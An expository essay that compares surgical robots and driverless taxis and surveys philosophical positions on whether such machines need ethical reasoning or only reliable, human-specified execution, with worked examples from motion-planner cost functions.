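# Do surgical robots and self-driving cars need ethical decision-making, or only reliable execution?

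## What these machines do, and what counts as an ethical decision

Surgical robots and self-driving cars both do physical work close to people and can injure them. In an operating theatre, a robot cuts a cavity for a hip implant into a patient's thigh bone. A surgeon has approved the shape of the cavity beforehand and watches the robot cut. On a city street, a driverless taxi comes up behind a cyclist and must either pass or wait, without anyone having approved that particular manoeuvre. Philosophers, engineers and surgeons disagree about whether such machines need some capacity to weigh right and wrong, or only need to do what people designed them to do, without error. The answer depends partly on how the machines work and partly on what we mean by an ethical decision.

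Surgical robots and self-driving cars are both preprogrammed robots, meaning that people have fixed the goal and procedure in advance, although each machine adjusts its movements to its sensor readings. Reliable execution means carrying out that procedure correctly every time, within the conditions the designers had in mind. Those conditions (place, weather, speed, type of patient) make up the machine's operating domain once a maker or regulator has approved the machine for them.

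### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots carry out no part of an operation on their own. The best known, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system, is a leader-follower machine, in which the surgeon moves hand controls at a console and the instruments inside the patient reproduce the movements. The surgeon makes any moral choice that comes up during the operation, just as they would when using a scalpel.

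A smaller group of machines runs a programmed sequence under supervision. An example is the TSolution One, Think Surgical's bone-milling robot and a successor to Robodoc. Its software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy. The surgeon checks the plan and registers the anatomy, which means matching the plan to the bone's actual position. The robot then removes the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor.

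*Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) describes the same pattern in two other specialties. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In stereotactic radiosurgery, which treats a target inside the skull with focused radiation instead of a blade, the robotic platform delivers a dose that clinicians have planned. In all of these procedures, the machine rather than the surgeon's hand alters the tissue.

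Researchers grade surgical robots from 0 to 5 by level of autonomy, meaning how much of the task the machine does without a person. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this scale to every surgical robot cleared from 2015 to 2023 by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots. SAE, the professional body of automotive engineers, defines a scale with the same numbers for driving in its standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The table sets the two scales side by side.

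| Level | Surgery | Robots in the count by Lee and colleagues | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | outside their scale | No automation: a person drives, with warnings or momentary interventions at most |
| 1 | Robot assistance: the robot moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) | Driver assistance: the system handles steering or speed |
| 2 | Task autonomy: the robot runs preprogrammed actions for one surgical task | 4 (8%) | Partial automation: the system handles steering and speed, and the person still drives and monitors |
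| 3 | Conditional autonomy: the system generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 (6%) | Conditional automation: the system drives, and a person must take over on request |
| 4 | High autonomy: the robot makes decisions under a surgeon's supervision | 0 | High automation: the system drives within a limited area and needs no driver |
| 5 | Full autonomy: no surgeon takes part | 0 | Full automation: the system drives everywhere, in all conditions |

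The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. The four at level 2 include a waterjet that removes prostate tissue along a treatment map. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* that no surgical robot has reached level 5. Outside the operating theatre, Gumbs and his co-authors count pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as effectively level 5, because they sense, decide and act on a patient for years with no clinician involved.

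These ratings depend on who assigns them. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at level 3 because the system generates a plan for the individual patient, while Gumbs and colleagues put it at level 4 because the machine does the cutting itself. Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that the systems it clears have no autonomy. Because the same kind of machine can be rated as having no, moderate or high autonomy, its level cannot settle whether it makes ethical decisions.

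*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises an international technical report on medical equipment that divides autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In bone milling, the software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it by approving or changing it, the robot executes it, and the surgeon monitors. The surgeon therefore makes the most important choice before the robot starts cutting. Lee and colleagues find this arrangement across the current level 2 and level 3 robots, whose makers limit the risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the machine will do.

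### Self-driving cars

A driving level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the whole car, so the same car can operate at level 2 on a motorway and at level 0 once the driver switches the feature off. The levels also describe roles. In SAE's example, a person who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver, but is neglecting that role.

The taxi in the opening example has no one in that role. A summary chart from SAE (2021) lists a "local driverless taxi" as an example of level 4. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the people inside a level 4 vehicle are only passengers, and the system can operate only in limited service areas.

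The taxi's software runs through a chain of steps many times a minute. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a list of objects, such as a cyclist, a parked van or an oncoming car, with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible futures with a probability for each. The planner compares possible paths for the taxi and picks one, and a controller turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. Some newer systems learn large parts of this chain from driving data, but the classic version is easier to inspect.

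The planner chooses a path using a cost function, a formula that gives each candidate path a single number. *Towards A General-Purpose Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Fluid Dynamics* (2024) uses a typical one, which adds up terms for safety, comfort and control effort. Each term has a weight that sets how much it counts relative to the others, and the planner chooses the path with the lowest total.

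A research planner in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) is simple enough to work through by hand. It combines seven target accelerations, from hard braking to moderate speeding up, with three positions in the lane: the centre and 0.75 metres to either side. It discards paths that break limits on speed, curvature and the like, which leaves about 15 per scene, and scores the rest as follows:

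cost = 100 × collision + 10 × clearance + 1 × progress + 1 × comfort

The collision term is 1 if the car's outline overlaps another road user's during the predicted seconds, and 0 otherwise. The clearance term is 0 while the gap to other road users is 4 metres or more. Below that it is ((4 − gap) / 4)², averaged over time. The progress term is minus the distance travelled along the route, in metres, divided by 50, so progress lowers the cost. The comfort term grows with hard acceleration and jerky movement.

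The planner averages over the predicted futures according to their probabilities, so a 1% chance of collision adds one point to a path's penalty. Fifty metres of progress subtracts one point. The weights therefore determine how much progress offsets a given risk, whether or not anyone thought of them that way.

The planner uses the same arithmetic to decide whether to pass the cyclist. Suppose that passing would put the taxi 1 metre from the bicycle for a tenth of the predicted time and at least 4 metres away for the rest. The clearance penalty is 10 × 0.1 × 0.5625, or about 0.56 points, which 28 metres of progress would cancel. If collision risk and comfort are equal, the planner passes when doing so takes the taxi more than 28 metres further than waiting well behind. This threshold follows from the weights, not from a rule that an engineer wrote about 28 metres.

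In some designs, no other benefit can outweigh a predicted collision. The cost function in *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (2026) gives any predicted overlap with another vehicle an infinite penalty. *Mosaic* (2026) filters out unsafe paths, then multiplies each remaining path's score by three safety measures, so a zero on any of them reduces the score to zero. Both designs still have to rank the paths with no predicted collision, which can mean weighing slightly more room for someone else against slightly more progress for the passenger.

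People commonly set the weights by trial and error. *Utilizing Priors in Sampling-based Cost Minimization* (2024) describes those in its own planner as "highly sensitive and hand-tuned", so a small adjustment by an engineer can change which path the machine takes.

Cyclists are a standard test of this balance. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from the premise that current driving software is too cautious around cyclists, while human drivers are often too aggressive. It aims for a car that passes at a reasonable distance and speed, in the shortest possible time. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) places the cyclist on a narrow two-way road and weights obstacle clearance and traffic rules separately. The two can conflict on such a road, because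 leaving the cyclist enough room may mean crossing into the oncoming lane.

These are all research planners, and the software in a commercial taxi may be quite different. But its makers must also decide, through explicit weights or training, how much delay to accept in exchange for more room.

The milling robot and the taxi thus differ in what people fixed beforehand. The robot has a plan for one patient, and the surgeon can inspect the intended cavity before the cutting starts. The taxi has a fixed method for choosing among paths, but nobody listed the paths or described each situation beforehand. Its software generates the options, selects one and executes it without a person's approval. Engineers can examine the method and test it over many scenes, but they cannot approve each result in advance the way the surgeon approves the plan.

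### Kinds of ethical agent

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the philosopher James Moor, provides terms for discussing whether the taxi's selection counts as an ethical decision, and most of the debate still uses them.

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's mildest example is a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. The da Vinci arm qualifies because it can help or hurt a patient, and so does a car on cruise control.

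An implicit ethical agent is designed to avoid wrong outcomes, usually through safety or security features, without itself representing any ethical consideration. Moor mentions cash machines that must pay out the right sum and cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are approaching the ground. A surgical example would be a milling robot that stops cutting when the bone shifts. Automatic emergency braking is a clear example in cars.

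An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose what to do. When principles conflict, it can work out a reasonable resolution. Moor considered sophisticated machines of this kind futuristic when he wrote, so these examples are hypothetical. A surgical robot that found unexpectedly fragile bone halfway through an operation might weigh the patient's stated wishes against the benefit of continuing. A car might represent a cyclist's safety and a passenger's interest in arriving on time as the claims of two people, and reason about which should take priority.

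Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements, but they have consciousness, intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something) and free will as well. The surgeon and an ordinary human driver are both full ethical agents. Moor thought work on explicit agents could continue without settling whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent.

On this scheme the taxi's planner looks like an implicit agent. It computes overlaps between rectangles and gaps in metres, and its formula doesn't represent the cyclist as a person who is owed anything. Yet the ratio between the clearance weight and the progress weight determines how much of the cyclist's clearance the planner will give up to save the passenger time. Whoever set those weights decided, knowingly or not, how much each person's interests count.

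Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two of the founders of machine ethics, instead distinguished operational morality from functional morality. A machine has operational morality when its designers and users have foreseen the morally important situations and built in the responses, so that they keep control of the moral significance of its behaviour. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* presents this as an extension of ordinary safety engineering. A machine has functional morality when it can itself assess some morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. Wallach and Allen placed machines along two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations, and their categories do not match Moor's exactly. For instance, an aircraft autopilot has some functional morality under their scheme, despite its low sensitivity to values, but is an implicit agent under Moor's.

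The term "artificial moral agent" is also common in arguments about what engineers ought to build. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) applied it to machines that could make decisions about privacy, rights and the welfare of others, and contrasted these with the driverless trains of the time, which it called "ethically oblivious". *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) defines the term more narrowly, as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without live human input and whose reasoning goes beyond decisions about safety and security. Emergency braking and a cutter that stops itself do not meet that definition.

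van Wynsberghe and Robbins also separate being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role, which means that people have handed the machine itself a moral decision. The milling robot works where a mistake could cripple someone, but its task contains no moral decision so long as the surgeon has made the choices in the plan. Whether the same holds for the taxi is harder to say, because its task includes choosing how close to come to a stranger.

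There are three main positions on what such machines need. The first is that preprogrammed robots need only execute their procedures reliably, with fewer errors than people make. The second is that machines must weigh ethical considerations themselves in situations their designers could not list. This is because, as Allen and colleagues argued, a complex system must take account of the harm its actions might do if it is to minimise harm. The third leaves ethical decisions to the people who design, regulate and supervise the machines, so that responsibility stays "tethered to humans", a phrase van Wynsberghe and Robbins take from the ethicists Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller.

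## The view that reliable execution is enough

People who hold this view accept that a robot's mistake can kill someone, but they deny that the robot must therefore reason about right and wrong. In their view, ethics requires only that the machine itself be accurate, have dependable safeguards and operate only in the conditions it was designed for. The main defenders are philosophers and computer scientists who write about robots in general or about cars and mention surgery only in passing.

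### Moral situations without moral roles

Much of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's argument rests on the difference between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A care home trains its therapy dog to be safe and reliable around frail residents, but nobody expects the dog to reason about ethics. A heart monitor in an intensive care ward is also valuable without reasoning about ethics. Their most detailed example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's speech and breathing. Corti gives its estimate to the operator, who decides what to do and remains responsible for the decision.

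These examples counter the claim, common among machine ethicists, that artificial moral agents are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that robots will certainly enter hospitals and armies. But people can still choose whether to give a robot a moral decision or make it themselves. Corti is useful even though people keep that decision, so they don't have to hand it over to have a useful machine. If they keep it, the robot doesn't need moral reasoning.

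The examples fit the milling robot better than the taxi, because Corti has an operator to report to and a driverless taxi has no driver. The dog is a closer match, because it moves about without anyone approving each step. An implanted defibrillator would support the argument better still, although van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not use it. It shocks the heart without a clinician's approval and without making any judgment about right and wrong. But it can shock only the patient who agreed to have it, whereas the taxi also puts strangers at risk.

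Machine ethicists also argue that moral reasoning would prevent harm. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz claimed that only morally competent robots could minimize harm to people, since any ordinary situation can become one in which every option hurts somebody. van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that nearly everything would then need moral reasoning. Industrial robots have killed people, and if harm includes the misuse of personal data, an internet-connected television or fridge can do harm too. People have always dealt with dangerous tools by adding safety features or limiting where the tools are used. A lift door has a sensor that stops it closing on passengers, a lawnmower has a guard over the blade, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. On this view, people want safe robots, and manufacturers should call them that. Calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about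 them, which may help to sell it but deceives the buyer.

The argument from complexity is harder to answer. Designers cannot predict everything a complex robot will do in an unfamiliar place, so machine ethicists conclude that the robot must be able to make its own ethical judgments. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude instead that people should restrict where such a machine operates. Their example is AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its designers may not know which move it will make next, but it can only make moves on a Go board, where they cannot hurt anyone.

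A car's operating domain is the equivalent of the Go board. The maker of a driverless taxi could narrow that domain further, to low speeds or to roads without bicycles, and each restriction would remove some situations that nobody foresaw. But a taxi is useful because it goes where people are, so it can't avoid cyclists and pedestrians entirely. Restricting the domain can make an encounter with a cyclist slower and more predictable, but someone still has to decide how much room the taxi should leave.

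Another argument for moral machines is that the public would trust them more. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish trust from reliance, because people feel betrayed when someone they trust lets them down but only disappointed when an object fails. To have confidence in robots, the public needs algorithms that outsiders can inspect, codes of conduct for designers, and standards and certificates for the development process. None of these requires a robot that reasons about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it inconsistent to ask the public to trust robots while saying that even the designers can't predict what the robots will do.

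Some machine ethicists expect machines to reason better than people about moral questions, because machines are impartial and never tire. Nobody could check this, because philosophers have no agreed standard of moral truth. If a machine found a moral truth that people had missed, people would have to take it on faith. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that making moral decisions may be part of a good life, as Aristotle thought, and that people who hand these decisions over to machines may lose the skill of making them.

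One of their examples is a problem for their own position. A couple have been drinking at home, and an argument turns violent. The woman runs to her car to escape, but its breathalyser lock detects alcohol and stops the engine from starting. They use this to show how difficult it is to program a machine to refuse immoral requests, since the right answer depends on details the machine does not have. Yet the lock traps her by executing its procedure perfectly. A defender of reliable execution can answer that the lock needs a manual emergency override, not moral reasoning. But that answer means reliable execution is enough only when people have chosen a good procedure.

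### The proposed moratorium

van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on the commercialisation of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Academics could continue to study such machines, while the public would not be exposed to them. The proposal would not affect a bone mill or a driverless taxi unless its maker claimed that it could reason about ethics.

Machine ethicists published responses. Poulsen et al. (2019) disagree about the reasons for building artificial moral agents but agree that studying them has considerable scientific value, which is compatible with banning only their sale. Formosa and Ryan disagree more directly, concluding that there are strong reasons to continue developing such agents responsibly.

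Another objection is that the moratorium is paternalistic. If the danger is that buyers will mistake a "moral" robot for a caring one, regulators could control the advertising. A ban would also stop people who understood exactly what they were buying. The possibility of a moral dilemma does not seem enough to justify a ban either, since few people would outlaw ignition locks because one might someday trap a person in danger. This is a good objection to prohibiting sales, but it does not show that a surgical robot or a car needs moral reasoning.

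### Cars as tools

In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni apply a similar argument to driverless cars. They treat a car as a tool, however sophisticated its software, and argue that autonomy comes in degrees. A hammer has none, a simple satellite navigation device has a little because it compares routes, and one that reroutes around an accident has more. But in their view, the machine always works towards a goal that people gave it. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can adapt to the furniture but cannot abandon the job on moral grounds.

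This affects how people should respond when a car goes wrong. Suppose a car learns from the traffic around it to exceed the speed limit. Society might try to improve a human driver's character, but the Etzionis say engineers should reprogram the car as they would any faulty tool, and that overriding it does the car no wrong.

In an essay for AI4Europe (2021), the philosopher Vincent Müller uses a toaster to explain the difference between following a rule and having an obligation. He describes a program that sets B to 1 when H is 1 and M is 0. If H stands for a human on the road, M for movement and B for the brake, the program seems to follow a duty not to hit people who are standing still. But a toaster can run the same rule, with H for a pressed button, M for overheating and B for the heating coils, and nobody thinks the toaster has a duty. Müller concludes that a good machine, like a sharp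 knife, is good because it serves its purpose well, and that the makers of machines are the ones obliged to ensure that they contribute to the overall good.

A toaster follows a rule without being a moral agent, so following a rule does not make a machine one. The rule can still matter morally, since an error in a self-driving car's rule could kill someone. Defenders of reliable execution therefore also have to explain where good rules come from.

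### Law, preferences and chance

Etzioni and Etzioni argue that the law supplies the rules for most driving decisions. Legislatures and courts, rather than individual drivers, have decided whether it is right to stop at a stop sign or keep to the speed limit, and a driverless car only needs to comply. They argue that advocates of machine ethics greatly overestimate how many decisions are left to the machine, because they treat questions that society has settled as if they were open.

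The law leaves other choices to individuals, such as whether to buy cleaner fuel or pick up a hitchhiker. Owners could make some of these choices through settings, as Tesla lets them do with the distance to the car in front. But most people keep whatever default they are given, even when the alternatives are simple. The Etzionis therefore propose an "ethics bot", a program that works out a person's moral preferences from thousands of records of their past actions, then instructs the car to follow them. If the owner buys recycled paper, drives a Prius and gives money to an environmental charity, the bot might have the car use cleaner fuel and switch off its engine at stops.

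They regard the Nest thermostat as a very simple ethics bot already in use. It observes a household for a week, learns what temperatures people prefer and saves energy when they are out. For anything more complex, they describe the ethics bot as a research agenda. They also address the worry that a bot might copy an owner who speeds past schools. They reply that the bot would apply only where the law leaves a choice, and that society leaves individuals only the choices it has judged, "rightly or wrongly", not to be significantly harmful.

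The remaining cases are rare emergencies that neither law nor preference covers. The Etzionis point out that these cases dominate the discussion of driverless cars, usually in the form of the trolley case, which permits only two actions, each certain to harm someone, and rules out any attempt to change the situation. They call the habit of reasoning from such cases the outlier fallacy, and think the legal saying that hard cases make bad law also applies to ethics. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013, and the Etzionis argue that crashes in which someone must choose a victim are very rare.

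When such a crash occurs, they would have the car choose at random who is harmed and have no-fault insurance compensate the victims. If the same kind of situation kept happening, people would update the law or the ethics bot to cover it.

### Safety engineering

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2013) argues that engineers should replace efforts to build moral machines with safety engineering. He says people need machines to be "inherently safe and law abiding", not to debate right and wrong. One reason is that ethical norms differ, so no ethical code could satisfy everyone. Another is that a machine that behaved only as morally as people do would sometimes act immorally, and nobody should accept that from a machine they had designed.

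The emphasis on law helps engineers deal with moral disagreement. People in a city may never agree on an ethical theory, but they share one set of traffic laws that engineers can test a car against. Laws differ between countries, but a manufacturer can adapt a car to local law without deciding which country has the better ethics.

In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yampolskiy compared safety engineering to ordinary product design, where the designer's concern is product liability and the test is whether the system strictly follows its formal specifications, which state precisely what it must and must not do. He said a military drone has to make an ethical decision if it is fully autonomous and chooses whom to shoot, but not if it locates possible targets and waits for a person to authorise fire.

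Yampolskiy developed this argument mainly for future machines with general intelligence, including machines that redesign themselves, and some of it barely applies to a robot that mills bone. For example, he fears that people who give machines moral authority will never be able to take it back, but a hospital can switch off its surgical robot. He also told Muehlhauser that safety engineering works only for machines that are not fully autonomous, and that people should not build fully autonomous ones. His argument is therefore strongest when a person authorises the important step.

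In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017) reaches a similar conclusion. She argues that a task needs moral competence when it involves some ambiguity, has no single correct answer and requires an understanding of a social situation. A cash machine does not need moral competence, because nobody doubts that it should pay out the right amount. Nor does an autopilot that manages a smooth landing, since it has to understand its physical surroundings and not a human relationship. The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues programmed a robot to stop other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole, and called it "minimally ethical". Applying the same test, Sharkey thinks the work is better described as addressing safety.

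She would keep robots out of jobs that need moral competence. A robot teacher would have to decide when to punish a child, and a robot carer when to stop an older person from doing something risky. Even a robot bartender might have to decide whom to refuse. On her account, reliable execution is enough only because people have first chosen suitable tasks. She does not clearly count driving as a suitable task, since she expects self-driving cars to face life-or-death decisions about whom to protect.

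Sharkey also has less confidence in the law than the Etzionis do. In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* (2017), she argues that complying with existing law is not enough, partly because legislators did not have robots in mind when they wrote it. For example, no law explicitly prevents a family from leaving an elderly relative almost entirely in the care of a machine. She adds that people in social situations not only follow rules but also judge what is appropriate, notice how others react and adjust what they do next time.

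### The argument applied to surgery

None of these authors works through an operation in detail, so the following is an inference from their arguments, not a view taken from surgeons or robot makers. A patient with a worn hip agrees to a replacement after hearing about the risks and the robot's role. The surgeon decides whether the operation is worthwhile, chooses the implant and approves the plan that the robot then executes. People make all the moral decisions about benefit, risk and the patient's wishes before the cutting begins.

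Each version of the argument applies to the milling robot. The surgeon keeps the moral role, and the robot has safety features and a narrow operating domain. Like the drone that waits for authorisation, it proposes an action for a person to approve. It also passes Sharkey's test, because the approved plan gives a single correct answer about where to cut, even if surgeons might disagree about the plan. Lee and colleagues found that makers already require the surgeon's review, so the view both describes and recommends existing practice.

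Suppose a surgical robot reaches unexpectedly fragile bone. A defender of reliable execution would have it stop and return the decision to the surgeon, who can weigh the benefit of continuing against the risk of a fracture, taking into account what the patient said beforehand. On this view, the robot must detect the problem reliably and stop safely, but it does not need to judge what the patient would have wanted.

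However, a robot that stops at every slight irregularity keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer. Someone has to decide how readily it should stop, weighing that harm against the risk that it will cut where it should not. This view is still easier to defend for surgical robots than for self-driving cars, because the surgeon can see that the robot has stopped and take over.

### The moral choices that remain

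The driverless taxi is harder to fit into the Etzionis' view because they distinguish two kinds of AI. An "AI partner" helps a person who stays in charge, as in a Tesla whose driver must remain alert. An "AI mind" replaces the person, as in the car without a steering wheel that Google was then developing. The Etzionis recommend partners for the foreseeable future, and they concede that machines would have to make moral decisions themselves if people were removed from the loop. A driverless taxi is much closer to an AI mind. They could reply that its maker and the law still set its limits, but by their own account those limits do not settle everything.

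The law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in many circumstances, but considerate drivers also keep well away from them. The Etzionis say that an ethics bot should decide whether a car stays close to the legal line or leaves a wide margin. In the research planner described earlier, the bot would do this by changing the weight on clearance. Doubling the weight for a considerate owner would raise the threshold for passing the cyclist from about 28 metres of progress to 56, and halving it for an impatient owner would lower the threshold to about 14. Whether a car passed the cyclist could therefore depend on who owned it.

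The choice of safety margin is a moral one, and the person whose preferences settle it is not the person at risk. It seems reasonable for a machine to copy its owner's taste in fuel or room temperature, but an owner's attitude to a stranger's safety is different, even when it stays within the law. In a taxi, it is also unclear whether the attitude that counts should be that of the company that owns the car or the passenger who uses it. Regulators could avoid both problems by setting a uniform margin, but they would then be making the moral choice.

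An ethics bot also comes close to being an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because it represents a person's moral preferences and uses them to choose what the car does. If the owner cares about both the environment and punctuality, the bot must trade one off against the other. The Etzionis insist that it only reads preferences and has none of the attributes of a moral agent, and it does not evaluate whether those preferences are good. But using moral preferences to choose actions goes beyond cutting accurately or braking in an emergency.

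A random choice requires less of the machine, which needs only a random number, but it still reflects a moral position. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five. A coin toss gives each person an even chance of escape, but the expected number of people hit is three, whereas under a rule that always spared the larger group, it would be one. Whoever programs the coin toss has decided that equal chances matter more than the number of people harmed. The Etzionis object to trolley cases partly because those cases rest on the assumption that two deaths are obviously worse than one, so they may accept that result. Many people would not, and compensating the victims through no-fault insurance does not show that the rule was right.

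These examples rule out the stronger version of the view, that law and reliable engineering leave no moral questions to settle. Someone must still specify how close the taxi may come to a cyclist and what gain justifies coming that close, and the car can execute a bad answer as reliably as a good one. But the examples do not prove that the car itself must reason about ethics, since people can decide on the clearance weight and the coin toss in advance, and the car can apply them without representing anyone's claims.

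## The view that the machine must weigh ethical considerations itself

Machine ethicists, who study how to build ethical considerations into machines, doubt that people can settle every ethical question in advance, although an engineer can settle some, such as what clearance weight a taxi uses or whether it chooses at random in an emergency. Wallach and Allen argued that robots need moral capacities of their own to keep them from harming people, and Scheutz took a similar view. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson want an ethical principle to guide everything a machine does, so that it can handle cases nobody anticipated and people can check its reasons afterwards.

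The Andersons restate their position in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where eight authors answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins separately and often disagree with one another. Formosa and Ryan (2021) give a more unified defence in *Making Moral Machines*. They do not want every machine to reason morally. For example, a toaster only has to be safe, even though it can burn someone. They also distinguish machines that handle moral questions in one domain, such as driving, from machines that could handle them in any domain, and think engineers could already build a crude version of the first kind.

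Few writers go even that far. Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 and found that only one, by Formosa and Ryan, openly advocated developing such machines, while two clearly opposed it and seven took neither side. A single reviewer chose the papers, partly by following citations, so the count is only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

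### The argument from unforeseen situations

The main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In some situations, the machine must act before a person can intervene.
2. No list of instructions covers every situation the machine will meet.
3. In some of the situations that the list leaves out, one person's interests conflict with another's.
4. The machine therefore needs a way to weigh those interests itself.

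The premise about speed is most plausible for cars. Formosa and Ryan point out that a car in an emergency has no time to consult anyone. Ben Byford, one of the eight respondents, adds that passengers are unlikely to stay alert throughout a ride, so it may be safer for a car never to hand back control than to do so at short notice. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, Yampolskiy and the Etzionis would keep a person in charge, replying that people don't have to build machines that leave them no time. Yampolskiy would not build fully autonomous machines at all. This is a good reply for most surgical robots, which can usually stop and wait. But for driverless taxis it is an argument against having them, and it leaves open how one already on the road should behave.

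Opponents also try to avoid the problem of incomplete instructions by simplifying the machine's surroundings, which the philosopher Scott Robbins calls envelopment. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a closed box, so it cannot hit anyone the way a humanoid robot at a sink could. According to Formosa and Ryan, Robbins thinks a self-driving car would need a separate zone with signs it can read in any weather and no human drivers, pedestrians or cyclists. They object that everyone outside the zone would still be exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous than self-driving cars. Even inside the zone, one car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get through the barrier.

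The Etzionis have another reason to doubt the importance of this premise: the law already covers most driving decisions. Alan Winfield accepts that robots will behave unpredictably because the world around them is unpredictable, but he denies that this is a special reason to build artificial moral agents.

Hardly anyone denies that interests sometimes conflict. The Etzionis say only that crashes in which someone must choose a victim are very rare. Formosa and Ryan agree that safer cars would have fewer of these crashes, because a car that brakes sooner may not hit anyone, but they think some would remain. They also mention a robotic triage nurse with too little medicine for the patients who need it, a shortage that making the robot more reliable would not fix.

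The weakest part of the argument is the step from its premises to its conclusion. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas expects future machines with general intelligence to need moral reasoning, but he would have the law settle crash dilemmas. The car would work out the facts and apply rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". Its programmers would use ethical principles to write those rules, but the car would not represent the principles. Rosas can therefore accept that interests conflict and that the car must act at once, and still deny that it needs to reason about ethics.

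An example from Formosa and Ryan shows how narrow the remaining disagreement can be. They imagine a car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because that maximises total happiness. They classify this car as a simple artificial moral agent, though they do not recommend building it. A planner with a cost-function term for the number of people hit would swerve the same way, and most engineers would call it an implicit ethical agent at most. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that the line between implicit and explicit agents is unclear in marginal cases, and this seems to be one of them.

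The Andersons have a better reason for wanting an explicit principle: it could apply to considerations nobody put on a list. The four-term planner described earlier can score a path in a street it has never seen, but only on collisions, clearance, progress and comfort. If the taxi were blocking an ambulance, none of those terms would account for the harm to the patient inside. A machine that followed a principle of preventing serious harm could in theory determine that it should move, but it would also need information about what an ambulance is for and how the delay might hurt someone. Engineers could instead add a rule about ambulances, as traffic law does, but they would then have to anticipate other cases too.

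### Replies to the safety argument

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if a risk of harm were enough to require moral reasoning, nearly every machine would need it. Formosa and Ryan reply with a narrower test. A machine may need moral reasoning when doing nothing would allow harm, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with another value. Even then, it needs to make the judgement itself only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. A toaster fails this test, but Formosa and Ryan think self-driving cars and some care robots pass it.

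Their example of harm through inaction is a robot beside a river that will not push anyone in but may have no reason to rescue someone who falls. The Andersons make a similar point with a robot that looks after a young child and might push the child over, causing a small injury, to keep the child from running in front of a car. These examples show that safety requires more than avoiding contact. A defender of reliable execution could still include rescue in the robot's specification, as engineers do with automatic emergency braking.

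Conflicts between safety and other values are harder to handle in this way. The philosopher Fabio Fossa describes a patient who is physically weak but able to make her own decisions. She decides to stop eating, and her care robot keeps feeding her without hurting her. The robot executes its procedure safely but overrides her choice. Surgery raises the same issue when a patient has consented to one procedure and refused another, although the surgeon normally deals with that before the robot starts.

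In Winfield's experiments with the hole, the robot could not always save everyone. Some critics say that a more capable robot would solve this problem better than a more ethical one. Formosa and Ryan call this a false choice. A more capable robot could rescue more people, but it would sometimes still have to decide whom to rescue first.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also objected that there is no agreed moral theory to program. Formosa and Ryan answer that people have to make decisions despite moral disagreement, and so does a car in an unavoidable crash. Rosas adds that most people already agree on a moral minimum, including human rights. The Andersons are more cautious and would not let a machine act autonomously in any domain where there is no consensus on what it should do. Applied strictly, their rule would keep driverless cars off the road, because people disagree about crash dilemmas.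 This surprising result for machine ethics brings the Andersons close to the opponents who want a person to keep the moral decisions.

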